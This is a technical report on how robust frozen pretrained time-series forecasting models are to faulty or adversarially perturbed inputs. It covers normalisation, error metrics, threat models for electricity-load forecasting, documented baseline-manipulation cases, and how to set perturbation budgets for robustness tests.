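# Robustness of frozen pretrained forecasting models to perturbed inputs

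## Pretrained forecasting models and what it means to use them frozen

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the hourly load on a power line. Forecasting means predicting the next values from the earlier ones. For decades, forecasters fitted a separate statistical model, such as ARIMA or exponential smoothing, to each series or dataset, and refitted it when the data changed. A pretrained forecaster replaces these separate models with one neural network. Its developers train it once on a large collection of series, often millions, and users then apply it to series outside that collection. Researchers call such a network a time series foundation model.

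Most users never touch the network's weights, the numbers set by training. According to Google Cloud's *The TimesFM model*, customers of the BigQuery data warehouse can forecast with Google's TimesFM without creating or training their own model. Only the input changes from one forecast to the next. Meters stick, readings get lost in transmission, and someone with access to the data may alter it on purpose. Robustness is the degree to which the forecast stays accurate when that happens.

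### One forecast from start to finish

Take a customer's hourly electricity consumption. In one of the settings that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready*, used for their attacks on six pretrained forecasters, the model receives the last 128 readings, a little over five days, and predicts the next 48. The 128 readings are the context and the 48 hours to come are the horizon. In symbols, with context length $L = 128$ and horizon $H = 48$,

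$$\hat{x}_{t+1:t+H} = f_\phi(x_{t-L+1:t}),$$

where $x$ stands for actual values, $\hat{x}$ for predicted ones and $\phi$ for the weights. The forecast is zero-shot if the model has had no training, adaptation or fine-tuning on this dataset, which is how Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, define the term.

A model fitted to two years of this customer's data would encode the customer's usual weekly pattern in its parameters. The zero-shot model's parameters encode only general regularities of time series, so everything specific to the customer has to come from those 128 numbers. If some of them are wrong, the model has no other data about the customer to offset the errors.

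### Where an altered value enters

Series come in very different units, so nearly every pretrained forecaster first rescales the context. Chronos-2, Amazon's current model, computes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the context, transforms each value, and uses the same two statistics at the end to turn the network's output $\hat{z}$ back into the original units:

$$\tilde{x}_t = \sinh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{x_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \hat{x}_{t+h} = \mu + \sigma \sinh(\hat{z}_{h}).$$

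Reversible instance normalisation normalises a model's input and reverses the normalisation on its output. Chronos-2 adds the inverse hyperbolic sine, $\sinh^{-1}$, which is roughly linear near zero and roughly logarithmic far from it, so it compresses extreme values.

Because $\mu$ and $\sigma$ depend on every reading, one altered reading changes all 128 inputs. Suppose the readings average 50 kilowatt-hours with a standard deviation of 10, and a faulty transmission turns a single 50 into 500. The mean rises only to about 53.5, but the standard deviation jumps to about 41. The gap between readings of 40 and 60 shrinks from 1.76 normalised units to about 0.48, so the daily cycle that the model needs for its forecast shrinks to roughly a quarter of its former height. The fault also magnifies errors when the network's output is converted back to kilowatt-hours. Near the middle of the range,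 an output error of 0.1 becomes a forecast error of about 4 kilowatt-hours instead of 1. The inverse hyperbolic sine reduces the spike itself from 10.9 standard deviations to 3.1 units, but it acts after the spike has inflated $\sigma$.

Other changes carry over directly to the forecast. If a badly calibrated meter adds 5 to every reading, $\mu$ rises by 5, the normalised values do not change, and the forecast is 5 too high. Redesigning the network would not remove this error, because the network receives the same input with or without it.

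Models normalise their inputs differently, which changes how an altered value affects the forecast. The t0 models from The Forecasting Company normalise each value with statistics from the steps up to and including that one (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026, *t0*). A false reading on the last day therefore leaves the normalised inputs of the earlier days unchanged, although it still shifts the final $\mu$ and $\sigma$ that rescale the forecast. *Foundation or Formula* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) reports, from the model's documentation and configuration file, that Google's TimesFM-3 normalises iteratively and also removes a straight-line trend from strongly trending inputs. An altered value in such a series could therefore tilt the fitted line as well as move the mean.

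When the data system flags a reading as missing, Chronos-2 leaves it out of $\mu$ and $\sigma$, fills the gap with zero (the mean) after normalisation, and records the gap in a separate mask. If the system instead logs the same outage as zero consumption, the false zero counts towards both statistics and the mask marks it as valid, so the same physical fault gives the model a different input.

After normalisation, most models cut the context into patches, which are short runs of consecutive values that the network handles as single tokens. Chronos-2 uses patches of 16 values, so the example gives eight tokens. TimesFM-3 uses patches of 32 and would give four. A small network converts the values of a patch, together with their positions and the missing-value mask, into one vector. Altering one reading therefore changes the vector for its whole patch.

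The core of the model then spreads the change further. Most of these models have a transformer core, whose attention layers combine information across tokens. In encoder-only transformers, each token receives information from the entire context, whereas in decoder-only ones it receives information only from itself and earlier tokens. An altered value in a decoder-only model therefore cannot affect the tokens before it, but it does affect the last one, from which the forecast starts. A recurrent core, such as that of TiRex, processes the series once in order and carries a running state forward, so an altered value spreads in much the same way as in a decoder-only transformer.

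TabPFN-TS began as a model for tables, and *From Tables to Time* (Hoo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) made it a forecaster by turning each time step into a row. The row's columns describe the moment (its position in the series, the hour, the day of the week and so on), and the measured value is the quantity to predict, left blank in rows for future time steps. An altered reading directly changes only one row. However, some columns encode cycles that a Fourier transform has picked out of the history, and a large enough disturbance could change which cycles it picks, altering columns in every row, including future ones.

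A forecasting model outputs either a point forecast, which is one number for each future hour, or a description of the uncertainty. Some models describe the uncertainty with a quantile forecast, which gives several numbers for each hour. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the value that consumption should stay below nine times in ten. Other models output a probability distribution, and users can draw samples from it.

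Robustness also depends on how many passes a model needs to produce a forecast. Chronos-2 predicts up to 1,024 steps in a single pass, whereas a step-by-step model predicts one stretch, appends it to the context, and predicts the next stretch from the result. If an altered reading distorts one stretch, the distorted forecast becomes input for the rest. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) lists compounding error among the drawbacks of the patch-by-patch method in earlier TimesFM versions, and TimesFM-3 no longer uses that method. Salesforce's Moirai 2.0 (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) still does, but it continues the forecast from each of nine quantiles, which yields 81 candidate values, and reduces these to nine before the next step. This keeps the uncertainty in the forecast from collapsing onto one path, but it doesn't help if the first stretch is already wrong.

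### The models and their versions

Seven model families recur in the robustness literature. For each family, the table gives the design of the earlier model and then lists the newer versions. The earlier models in the first six rows are the ones Zhang and colleagues attacked. The descriptions of TimeMoE and UniTS also draw on *Time-MoE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *UniTS* (Gao, Koker and colleagues, 2024). Release dates for Chronos-2 and Moirai 2.0 come from *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (2025), details of TiRex-2 from *TiRex-2* (Podest, Pichler and colleagues, 2026), and details of the newest TabPFN-TS from the technical report *TabPFN-3* (2026).

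| Family | Input token | Core | Output | Decoding | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (Google) | Patch | Decoder-only transformer | Point | Patch by patch | TimesFM-3 (August 2026): 330M parameters, nine quantiles, one pass |
| Chronos (Amazon) | Single value, rounded into a bin | Encoder-decoder transformer | Distribution over bins | Step by step | Chronos-2 (October 2025): 120M, encoder-only, patches, 21 quantiles, one pass |
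| Moirai (Salesforce) | Patch of varying size | Encoder-only transformer | Mixture of distributions | One pass | Moirai 2.0 (August 2025): 11.4M, decoder-only, nine quantiles, step by step |
| TimeMoE | Single value | Decoder-only transformer with mixture of experts | Point | Step by step | 2024 release, up to 2.4B |
| UniTS | Patch | Transformer with attention over time and variables | Point | One pass | 2024 release |
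| TabPFN-TS | Table row | Transformer for tables | Distribution over bins | One pass | TabPFN-TS-3 (May 2026): further training on synthetic series |
| TiRex | Patch | Recurrent network (xLSTM) | Quantiles | One pass | TiRex-2 (2026): 38.4M active for one series, 82.5M for several |

A mixture of experts, the distinguishing feature of TimeMoE, is a set of parallel sub-networks of which only a few process any given token.

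The last column matters when reading older results, because three of the families have changed their basic design since Zhang and colleagues tested them. For Chronos, the change is directly relevant to robustness. The original model rounded every scaled value into one of a fixed set of bins, so a small enough alteration could disappear in the rounding. Chronos-2 takes continuous values without this rounding. A robustness figure for "Chronos" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the version is given. The newest version is also not necessarily the one in use. Ebrahim and colleagues point out that the licence for TimesFM-3's weights covers only non-commercial use, which gives a company that hosts its own models a reason to stay with an earlier release.

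### Frozen, fine-tuned, and given examples

A frozen model runs with the weights its developers released. Zhang and colleagues ran their tests this way, using the official weights unchanged. A bad input does not alter the weights, so the next forecast starts from the same $\phi$. The treatment of the data can still vary, since $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are recomputed for each context.

Fine-tuning continues training on data that the user chooses, which produces a different $\phi$. A model is frozen if the evaluator leaves its weights unchanged, regardless of how it was trained before. For example, TabPFN-TS-3's developers produced it by fine-tuning, but anyone who downloads it and does not change its weights is using a frozen model.

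Some models accept extra examples alongside the history, such as the consumption of neighbouring households, and pick up patterns from them during the forecast. Unlike fine-tuning, this doesn't change the model's weights. Sen and Zhou (2025), in *Time series foundation models can be few-shot learners*, gave TimesFM this ability through a further round of pretraining. Chronos-2 has it from the start, through attention layers that connect any series the user puts in the same group. On fev-bench, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, Ansari and colleagues found that this grouping raised the model's win rate against its competitors by 10.7 percentage points.

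The weights stay frozen, but the input for one household's forecast can now include other households' readings, so an attacker or a broken meter can change the forecast through those readings. Chronos-2 has a mode that places every series in a batch in one group, where a customer's forecast can depend on which other customers are in the batch. A test that compares clean and altered inputs has to keep the same series in the group, or it will measure the effect of changing the group along with the effect of the perturbation.

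UniTS is a borderline case. Gao and colleagues adapt it to a new dataset by training a few additional input vectors, called prompt tokens, while the main network stays fixed. They describe the model as frozen in this setting, and on 20 forecasting datasets it did slightly better than with full fine-tuning, with a mean absolute error of 0.376 against 0.381. But the prompt tokens are parameters fitted to the target data, so under this report's stricter usage a prompt-tuned model is neither frozen nor zero-shot.

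### Altered inputs and poisoned training data

From here on, a perturbation is any change to the context before the model processes it. Poisoning is a change to the data from which the model learns. Zhang and colleagues mention data poisoning as one way an attacker might exploit these models, but all their experiments alter the input at forecast time, so their results don't cover corrupted training sets.

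Whether a change to data counts as a perturbation or as poisoning depends on how a model uses the data, not on where the data is stored. Suppose an intruder edits last week's readings in a utility's database. The edit is a perturbation when a frozen model takes those readings as context, even though they are historical data, and it becomes poisoning if the utility later fine-tunes a model on them.

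The damage from a false reading also lasts for a different length of time than the damage from poisoning. With a context of 128 hours and a new forecast every hour, a false reading is part of the input for 128 successive forecasts and then drops out of the window. Poisoning changes the weights, so it can affect any forecast until somebody retrains or replaces the model. The limit on a false reading may not hold for streaming models such as TiRex-2, which can update a running state with each new patch without going back over the history. That state has no fixed window, so only experiments could show how long a false reading would continue to affect it.

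### Measuring the error

Every robustness test compares forecast errors, so the measures need exact definitions. The simplest is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome over the horizon:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} |x_{t+h} - \hat{x}_{t+h}|.$$

It has the units of the data, and 5 kilowatt-hours means one thing for a flat and another for a factory. The normalised mean absolute error, the main accuracy measure in Zhang and colleagues' study, divides by the size of the actual values:

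$$\text{NMAE} = \frac{\sum_{h=1}^{H} |x_{t+h} - \hat{x}_{t+h}|}{\sum_{h=1}^{H} |x_{t+h}|}.$$

If consumption over three hours is 40, 50 and 60 and the forecast was 44, 50 and 54, the MAE is 10/3, or about 3.3, and the NMAE is 10/150, or about 0.07. Zhang and colleagues measured an NMAE of 0.27 for TimesFM on unaltered electricity data, meaning its errors added up to 27% of total consumption. Clean error is the error on the unaltered context. NMAE becomes unstable when the actual values are close to zero, as solar panel output is at night.

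The mean squared error squares each miss before averaging:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} (x_{t+h} - \hat{x}_{t+h})^2.$$

In the three-hour example, the MSE is 52/3, or about 17.3, and the miss of 6 contributes more than twice as much as the miss of 4. A perturbation that causes large errors in a few hours therefore has a higher MSE than one that spreads the same total absolute error evenly, while the MAE is the same for both.

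None of these measures takes account of a forecast's stated uncertainty. The continuous ranked probability score does. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that the forecast assigns to an outcome of at most $z$, and let $x$ be what actually happened. Then

$$\text{CRPS}(F, x) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}\bigr)^2 \, dz,$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x \le z\}$ equals 1 if $x \le z$ and 0 otherwise. The score is low when the forecast puts most of its probability close to the outcome. A forecast that stakes everything on a single value has a CRPS equal to its absolute error, so the measure extends MAE to probabilistic forecasts.

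Evaluators rarely compute the integral exactly. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from 100 samples. For models that output quantiles, the usual substitute is the pinball loss

$$\rho_q(u) = u\,\bigl(q - \mathbf{1}\{u < 0\}\bigr), \qquad u = x - \hat{x}^{q},$$

where $\hat{x}^{q}$ is the forecast for quantile level $q$. At the 0.9 level, an outcome 5 above the forecast costs 4.5 and an outcome 5 below it costs only 0.5, which is right for a value that consumption should seldom exceed. Doubling this loss and averaging it over the levels from 0.1 to 0.9 approximates the CRPS. The approximation contains no quantile beyond the outermost levels, so it would miss a perturbation that distorted only the extremes of a forecast, and for a grid operator the extremes may be what counts.

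GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, applies this approximation, scales it by the size of the actual values, and divides it by the score of a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the last cycle. A score of 1 matches the naive forecast, and lower is better. Meyer and colleagues list scores on unperturbed inputs of 0.456 for TimesFM-3, 0.478 for TiRex-2, 0.485 for Chronos-2 and 0.516 for Moirai 2.0.

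Many of the same benchmarks also report the mean absolute scaled error, which divides the MAE by the average seasonal change within the context. A spike in the context inflates this divisor, so an evaluator who recomputes it on the perturbed context may see the score improve while the forecast gets worse. NMAE avoids this problem because it divides by future values, which don't change when the context is perturbed.

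## Deciding which input disturbances a deployed model will face

Before applying these measures, an evaluator must decide how to alter the context. There are endless ways to corrupt 128 numbers, many of which a deployed model would never face. Zhang and colleagues narrow the choice by asking what changes once a pretrained forecaster is deployed. The weights stay fixed while the input differs every time, so a test should vary the input.

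Documentation from several forecasting services supports the premise. According to Google Cloud's *Forecasting overview*, BigQuery's ARIMA_PLUS method trains one model for each time series, while TimesFM needs no training. AutoGluon, a machine-learning toolkit, lets users run pretrained forecasters on Amazon SageMaker without the fitting step in its standard workflow. In the database described in Apache IoTDB's *AINode*, a user calls a model such as Sundial with one SQL statement, which contains a query whose result becomes the model's input. Zhang, Ansari and colleagues (2026) see a general shift from task-specific training to "context construction plus inference" in *From Big Time Series Forecasting to Foundation Models for Structured Data*. If the user's work now consists of building the context, the user's mistakes will be in that context.

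Ordinary benchmarks offer little help in deciding which disturbances to expect. Hyndman (2026), in *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, points out that they rarely report how well a model performs when there are structural breaks or when data are irregular or missing.

### Where the argument weakens

Some forecasting functions train on the user's data. Snowflake's function, for example, trains a new model before it forecasts. Databricks' *ai_forecast function* lists a default version that fits a seasonal model to the submitted series and a newer version, in beta, that runs a pretrained forecaster, so an evaluator has to check which version a query calls.

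A pretrained model may not stay frozen. TimeGPT, a forecaster that Nixtla offers through an API, makes zero-shot forecasts by default, according to the documentation for its R package, nixtlar. But a user can request fine-tuning in the same call, and Nixtla says the service then trains on the submitted series for a chosen number of iterations before forecasting. A week of false readings would then alter the weights as well as the context. A test on frozen weights would miss part of the damage, so the evaluator has to repeat the fine-tuning for every altered series.

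Testing the model alone can be too harsh if the deployed system cleans its data first. A range check would catch the reading of 500 kilowatt-hours from the earlier example, and the model would receive a gap or an interpolated value instead. The evaluator should therefore alter the readings before the cleaning step and run the whole pipeline. How well cleaning protects the model depends on the source of the bad data. Hong (2017), in *Benchmarking robustness of load forecasting models under data integrity attacks*, expects it to remove some bad data but doubts that this is enough when hackers wrote the data. Luo, Hong and Gao (2022), in *A robust support vector regression model for electric load forecasting*, warn that intruders could change grid measurements in ways that conventional checks do not easily detect. Switching models can also remove a cleaning step. Google lists the removal of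 spikes and dips among the settings of ARIMA_PLUS and rates TimesFM's customisation as low, so a user who switches from ARIMA_PLUS to TimesFM may have to build that step separately.

Providers also change their models. Google Cloud's *BigQuery release notes* state that BigQuery updates automatically and that customers cannot go back to an earlier release. Customers can still choose the model in their query, and Google Cloud's *The AI.FORECAST function* lists TimesFM 2.5 as the default and TimesFM 3.0 as a preview option. Databricks plans to make its pretrained version the default, which would switch queries that name no version from a fitted model to a pretrained one. A robustness result for a hosted service applies to the version tested, so a change of version is a reason to repeat the test.

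The argument has a different weakness when the disturbance is deliberate. An attacker would need the actual outcome to maximise the forecast error, but has to act before it is known. Zhang and colleagues substitute the model's clean forecast for the outcome and push the new forecast as far from it as they can, but a forecast that moves a long way doesn't always get worse. Suppose the clean forecast for one hour is 50 and the attack raises it to 60. The error grows from 2 to 12 if consumption turns out to be 48, but shrinks from 12 to 2 if it turns out to be 62. The evaluator therefore has to score the attacked forecast against the actual outcome to know whether the attack did harm.

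Timing also limits which readings an attacker can change. Zhang and colleagues compute the perturbation from the complete context, which an attacker could do by intercepting the data on its way to the model. Someone tampering with a sensor has to choose each false reading before the next true one exists, and cannot change earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues also test attacks that change only a fraction of the time steps, by default those at the end of the context, where they found the models most sensitive. An attacker who gained access only recently could change those same steps, but without seeing the whole series in advance.

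### From the sensor to the forecast

Whether a disturbance is plausible depends on where it enters. The table follows an electricity reading from the customer to the model.

| Stage | What can go wrong by accident | Who could change it on purpose | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | A factory closes or a heatwave begins | A customer runs equipment differently to shape the record | Correct readings of unusual behaviour |
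| Meter or sensor | The device sticks, drifts or loses calibration | Someone with physical access | A flat stretch, a slow drift, an offset or a spike |
| Transmission | The network drops or delays messages | An intruder on the network | Gaps, displaced values or false values |
| Database | A clock change duplicates an hour, or units get mixed up | An employee or intruder with permission to write | False values anywhere in the history |
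| Cleaning and adding up | A rule fills gaps with zeros, or a total leaves out a missing meter | Someone who can edit the code | False zeros, straight lines or sudden steps |
| Outside data | A weather forecast is wrong or out of date | Someone who controls the weather feed | Wrong temperatures, including for future hours |
| Request to the model | A query selects the wrong column or period | An intruder between the database and the model | Any change to the entire context |

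Outside data matters more with the newest models because TimesFM 3.0 in BigQuery and the pretrained version in Databricks both accept covariates, which are additional series that help predict the target. A covariate can extend into the forecast horizon, as tomorrow's forecast temperature does. A test that alters only past load would miss errors in those future values.

A false reading can also stay in a hosted model's context for much longer than 128 hours. TimesFM 3.0 in BigQuery accepts up to 2,048 time steps (about 85 days of hourly data), and TimesFM 2.5 accepts up to 15,360 (640 days). With TimesFM 2.5, one error in the database could therefore affect every forecast for up to 640 days, although its influence may fade as the reading gets older.

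### Four families of disturbance

The accidents and interventions in the table suggest four kinds of test. Random noise represents many small, independent measurement errors. Gaps represent lost readings. Structured faults, such as a stuck meter or a displaced hour, have a recognisable shape and cause. Adversarial perturbations represent changes made by someone who searches for the most effective one.

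Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, explain why noise cannot replace structured faults in robustness tests. Independent noise changes each time step separately, whereas a frozen sensor produces an event with a beginning, a peak and an end, which a delay in the data pipeline may shift in time. Adding more noise never reproduces a stuck meter, so passing a high-intensity noise test gives no assurance that a model can handle that fault.

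Gaps in the data can belong on either side of that distinction. Deleting hours at random simulates a network that occasionally drops a message. But Zhao and colleagues point out that when a grid enters emergency operation, its monitoring loses whole blocks of readings around the critical moment. The daily cycle stays visible when twelve missing hours are scattered over a week, but twelve missing hours in a row can hide the onset of the emergency. A gap can also change how a service interprets the timestamps. Databricks infers the interval between readings from the most recent observations unless the user specifies it. According to its documentation, two entries 14 days apart yield a 14-day interval even if the series is weekly and one value is missing.

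Zhao and colleagues classify adversarial perturbations as unstructured, alongside noise, because they are defined by a mathematical limit rather than a physical cause. The label fits a search that may change every reading independently. It fits less well when an attacker can only add a constant to one meter, since the result looks exactly like a calibration fault. The evaluator still chooses the size and timing differently in the two cases, by searching for the worst case for an attack and by following known meter behavior for a fault.

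A real change in behaviour belongs to none of these families. If a factory closes, its low readings are correct, and a good forecaster should follow them. Testing how fast a model adapts to such a change is useful, but removing the change during data cleaning would make the forecast worse.

### What an attacker wants and knows

Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker by three properties: the aim, the changes within reach, and the knowledge of the model. An untargeted attack tries to move the forecast away from a reference in any direction. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular forecast, which Zhang and colleagues construct from the clean one:

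$$y_\tau = a\,\hat{x}_\tau + c(\tau).$$

Here $\hat{x}_\tau$ is the clean forecast for step $\tau$ of the horizon, $y_\tau$ is the forecast the attacker wants, $a$ scales the clean forecast, and $c(\tau)$ adds an offset that can vary by hour. With $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0$, the target is 10% below the clean forecast at every step. With $a = 1$, a $c$ that grows by the same amount each hour produces a slow drift, and a $c$ that is nonzero only between 17:00 and 20:00 produces a false evening peak. A negative $a$ flips the forecast, which would mean negative consumption for raw electricity load, so it makes sense only for values centred on their mean.

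Targeted attacks usually reflect a real attacker's motive better than untargeted ones. An operator who schedules too little generation faces a shortage, while one who schedules too much mainly wastes money. An untargeted test combines both errors, so it cannot show which one an attacker could cause.

White-box access, in which the attacker knows the weights, is a reasonable assumption for many pretrained forecasters because their developers have published the weights. IoTDB downloads the weights of its built-in models from Hugging Face, a public repository. Finnts, a forecasting package, uses a private Azure endpoint for Chronos-2, but the weights also come from Hugging Face. The endpoint's key controls who can request a forecast, but anyone can download the model and test perturbations on a copy. Google Cloud describes the univariate TimesFM model in BigQuery, also a hosted service, as an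 implementation of Google's open-source model. An attacker could prepare a perturbation on the public version, though differences in data handling might make it less effective on the service.

Black-box tests suit forecasting services whose users see only inputs and outputs. Databricks does not name the model behind the newer version of its forecasting service, and TimeGPT users reach the model through an API. An attacker may be able to query the same model as the victim from their own account, without breaking into the victim's. White-box access is less realistic when a model with public weights has been privately fine-tuned, because the attacker has only an approximation of the model in use.

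Zhang and colleagues' white-box attack requires the target model's context as well as its weights. An attacker who can rewrite the request has that context, but one who controls a single meter may have to guess the other readings, and a perturbation that works on the guess may fail on the real series.

### Manipulation on record

There appears to be no public report of an attack on a pretrained forecaster in service. The closest documented case involves a much simpler forecast. In 2007, New England's grid operator paid large customers for using less electricity than expected. It calculated a new participant's expected load for each hour as the average for that hour over five business days. The US energy regulator, FERC, found in its *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) that the paper mill Lincoln had inflated this average. During the five days, the mill cut its own generation and drew about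 19 megawatts instead of 16 from the grid between 7:00 and 18:00. It then returned to normal and collected payments for the apparent reduction. The extra electricity cost about $10,000, and the mill had received $379,016 by February 2008. FERC ordered it to repay this sum and set a $5 million penalty.

Every meter reading in this case was accurate, so checks for faulty data would have found nothing. The false impression lasted for months because the rules left the baseline unchanged on days when the operator accepted the mill's offer. In a pretrained forecaster, five manipulated days would fill almost all of a 128-hour context but only about 6% of a 2,048-hour one.

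Lincoln was probably not alone. According to the law firm Akin Gump, Rumford, another participant in the same programme, agreed to a $10 million penalty without admitting or denying the allegations. Chen and Kleit (*Money for Nothing?*, 2016) found that baselines in such programmes can be systematically higher than participants' estimated load, and considered manipulation the likely reason.

A more recent case involves suspected tampering with a weather sensor. On 6 and 15 April 2026, instruments at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris recorded sudden evening jumps in temperature, and several new accounts on the betting site Polymarket won large bets on the city's weather. According to DL News, France's weather service filed a complaint about tampering, citing physical findings on an instrument and an analysis of its data. Michigan Public (2026) reported later that month that the authorities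 were still investigating. If someone did tamper with the sensor, the aim was to change the reading, and any effect on a forecast would have been incidental. But load forecasters use temperature data, so the same act could disturb their inputs.

The evidence for attacks on load forecasts comes from simulations. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) found that false temperatures from an online weather service could push load forecasts in either direction, raising the cost of running the grid or causing customers to lose power. The simulated attacker needed no knowledge of the forecasting model. Hong's benchmark also used simulated attacks, but on older load models. These studies show that such attacks can work, but do not estimate how often anyone tries them. The documented cases involved crude changes with a financial motive, which resemble structured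 faults in shape more than the output of a gradient search.

### Choosing tests for next-day load

Suppose a utility supplies 200 megawatts on average and calculates its total load by adding readings from ten substations of about 20 megawatts each. At 10:00 every morning it forecasts each hour of the following day, so the horizon is 38 hours, of which the last 24 matter. It uses TimesFM 3.0 in BigQuery with the default context of 2,048 hours, and gives the model temperature as a covariate for past and future hours.

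The most important test is the loss of one substation's data shortly before the forecast. SQL's standard sum ignores missing values, so the total would fall by 10% without showing a gap, and the model would receive what looks like a real drop in demand. The evaluator should remove the substation's readings before summing, for periods from one hour to a day, and compare the result with that of a pipeline that marks the whole total as missing. The evaluator should separately test a substation that repeats its last value, because that error starts small and grows as true demand moves away from the stuck value. Shifting the data by one hour around a clock change covers the most likely timing fault.

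Random noise is a lower priority. If each substation's reading has an independent error of 1%, or 0.2 megawatts, the errors partly cancel in the total and leave a standard deviation of about 0.6 megawatts, or 0.3% of the load. One noise test at that level is enough to confirm that ordinary measurement error does no harm. The tests can omit tampering with a household meter, since a home using one kilowatt is only 0.0005% of the total.

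Temperature needs its own tests because weather forecasts are often inaccurate and the 2019 simulations also altered temperature inputs. The evaluator should shift tomorrow's forecast temperatures by the size of the weather service's past errors, leaving the load history unchanged, and then repeat the test with only the peak-demand hours shifted.

For the adversarial test, a plausible attacker controls one substation's data for the last day and wants the forecast for tomorrow's evening peak to be too low. The evaluator can therefore limit the search to the last 24 hours and to the 20 megawatts that this substation contributes. The attacker might have white-box access because Google has published TimesFM-3's weights, but the non-commercial licence may keep the utility from using them. The utility could instead run the search by querying the model through BigQuery, as a black-box attacker would.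 According to Google's documentation, Google will charge per token for TimesFM 3.0 from 1 December 2026, so the query budget would limit how thorough the search can be.

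## Setting the size of a perturbation and scoring the damage

The utility's adversarial test had two limits: the attacker could alter only the last 24 hours, and by no more than 20 megawatts. Together these limits form a perturbation budget. Zhang and colleagues set the budget for their attacks in the same two parts. If $\delta$ is the list of changes added to a context of $L$ readings, the attacker may choose any $\delta$ in the set

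$$\mathcal{S} = \{\delta \in \mathbb{R}^L : \|\delta\|_0 \le rL,\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\}.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_0$ is the number of readings that change and $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest single change. The share $r$ is at most 1. With 128 readings and $r = 0.25$, the attacker can alter at most 32 of them, each by at most $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues average their main results over 16 budgets, which are all the combinations of $r$ and $\epsilon$ when each can be 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1.

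Either limit alone would allow unrealistic inputs. If only the number of changes were limited, one reading could go from 50 kilowatt-hours to five million. A limit on size alone would let the attacker lower the whole history by $\epsilon$, which requires controlling the meter for the entire period. A common compromise limits the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. But a norm of 10 allows either one reading to move by 10, which takes one false message, or a hundred readings to move by 1 each, which takes four days of access.

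Because $r$ is the share of readings altered, a longer context means more altered readings at the same $r$. When Zhang and colleagues lengthen the context from 128 to 512 readings at $r = 0.5$, the number of altered readings rises from 64 to 256. Their comparison therefore changes both the number of altered readings and the amount of history the model receives. Holding the number of altered readings fixed would separate the two effects.

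The budget also does not specify the shape of the disturbance. Raising 32 consecutive readings by 5 resembles a calibration fault, and alternately raising and lowering them by 5 resembles jitter, yet both use the same budget. In *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) object that such limits cannot express risk in terms that operators and regulators use. They want evaluators to describe each disturbance by quantities such as its duration or the sensor failure rate, and to report these next to the error. This approach works well for accidents. When an attacker can choose the shape, evaluators still need a numerical limit, which they can translate into hours and megawatts.

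### Scaling the limit to the series

Because series differ widely in scale, $\epsilon$ has to depend on the series under test. Zhang and colleagues give this rule:

$$\epsilon^* = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{var}(x).$$

Taken literally, the rule doesn't make series comparable. Variance is the standard deviation squared, so the limit equals $\epsilon\sigma$ standard deviations, which grows with $\sigma$. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, a series with a standard deviation of 2 may move by 2 units (one standard deviation), while a series with a standard deviation of 10 may move by 50 units (five standard deviations).

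Even the choice of units changes how large a perturbation the rule allows. The household in the earlier example averages 50 kilowatt-hours with a standard deviation of 10, so the limit is 50 kilowatt-hours, enough for an attacker to set an average reading to zero or double it. If the utility stores the same data in megawatt-hours, the standard deviation is 0.01, the variance is 0.0001, and the limit is 0.00005 megawatt-hours. That is 0.05 kilowatt-hours, a thousandth of the previous limit.

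The problem disappears if the evaluator first standardises the context with its mean and standard deviation. The variance is then 1, and $\epsilon$ is a number of standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues seem to have done something like this. Their gradient attack ran for 300 iterations with a step size of 0.05, so unless they rescaled the step, it could move a reading by at most 15 units. One of their datasets counts births in the United States, which has about 10,000 a day. Changing readings by 15 births could hardly cause the thirtyfold rise in TimesFM's error that they report for this dataset, but changing them by 15 standard deviations could. The abstract of their December 2025 revision calls the budgets "normalized" without naming the divisor. The most plausible reading of $\epsilon = 0.5$ in their results is half a standard deviation, but this is an inference.

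The limit also depends on which data they standardised. If they standardised a whole series once and then applied the printed rule to each context, then at $\epsilon = 0.5$ a calm week with a standard deviation of 0.5 would get a limit of a quarter of its own standard deviation, while a turbulent week with a standard deviation of 2 would get a limit equal to its own standard deviation.

Other researchers scale perturbations differently. *Baguan-TS* (2026), which introduces a pretrained forecaster that accepts covariates, sets the size of its noise by multiplying the standard deviation of the original series by a chosen factor. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a study of pretrained models for tables, sets perturbation limits from 0.05 to 0.5 in standardised units. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) lets each value change by up to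 10% of its own magnitude. The table applies the three rules to a household reading of 50 kilowatt-hours, using a factor of 0.5 for each so that they can be compared.

| Limit | Data in kWh | Same data in MWh | After adding 100 kWh to every reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × variance | 50 kWh | 0.05 kWh | 50 kWh |
| 0.5 × standard deviation | 5 kWh | 5 kWh | 5 kWh |
| 0.5 × the reading itself | 25 kWh | 25 kWh | 75 kWh |

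Limiting a perturbation to a percentage of the reading makes sense for a meter whose error grows with the load. It fails for quantities with an arbitrary zero. A 10% limit allows a change of 2 degrees at 20 degrees Celsius, but 29 degrees if the same temperature is expressed in kelvins. It also allows no change to a reading of zero, so an attacker could not alter a solar panel's output readings at night.

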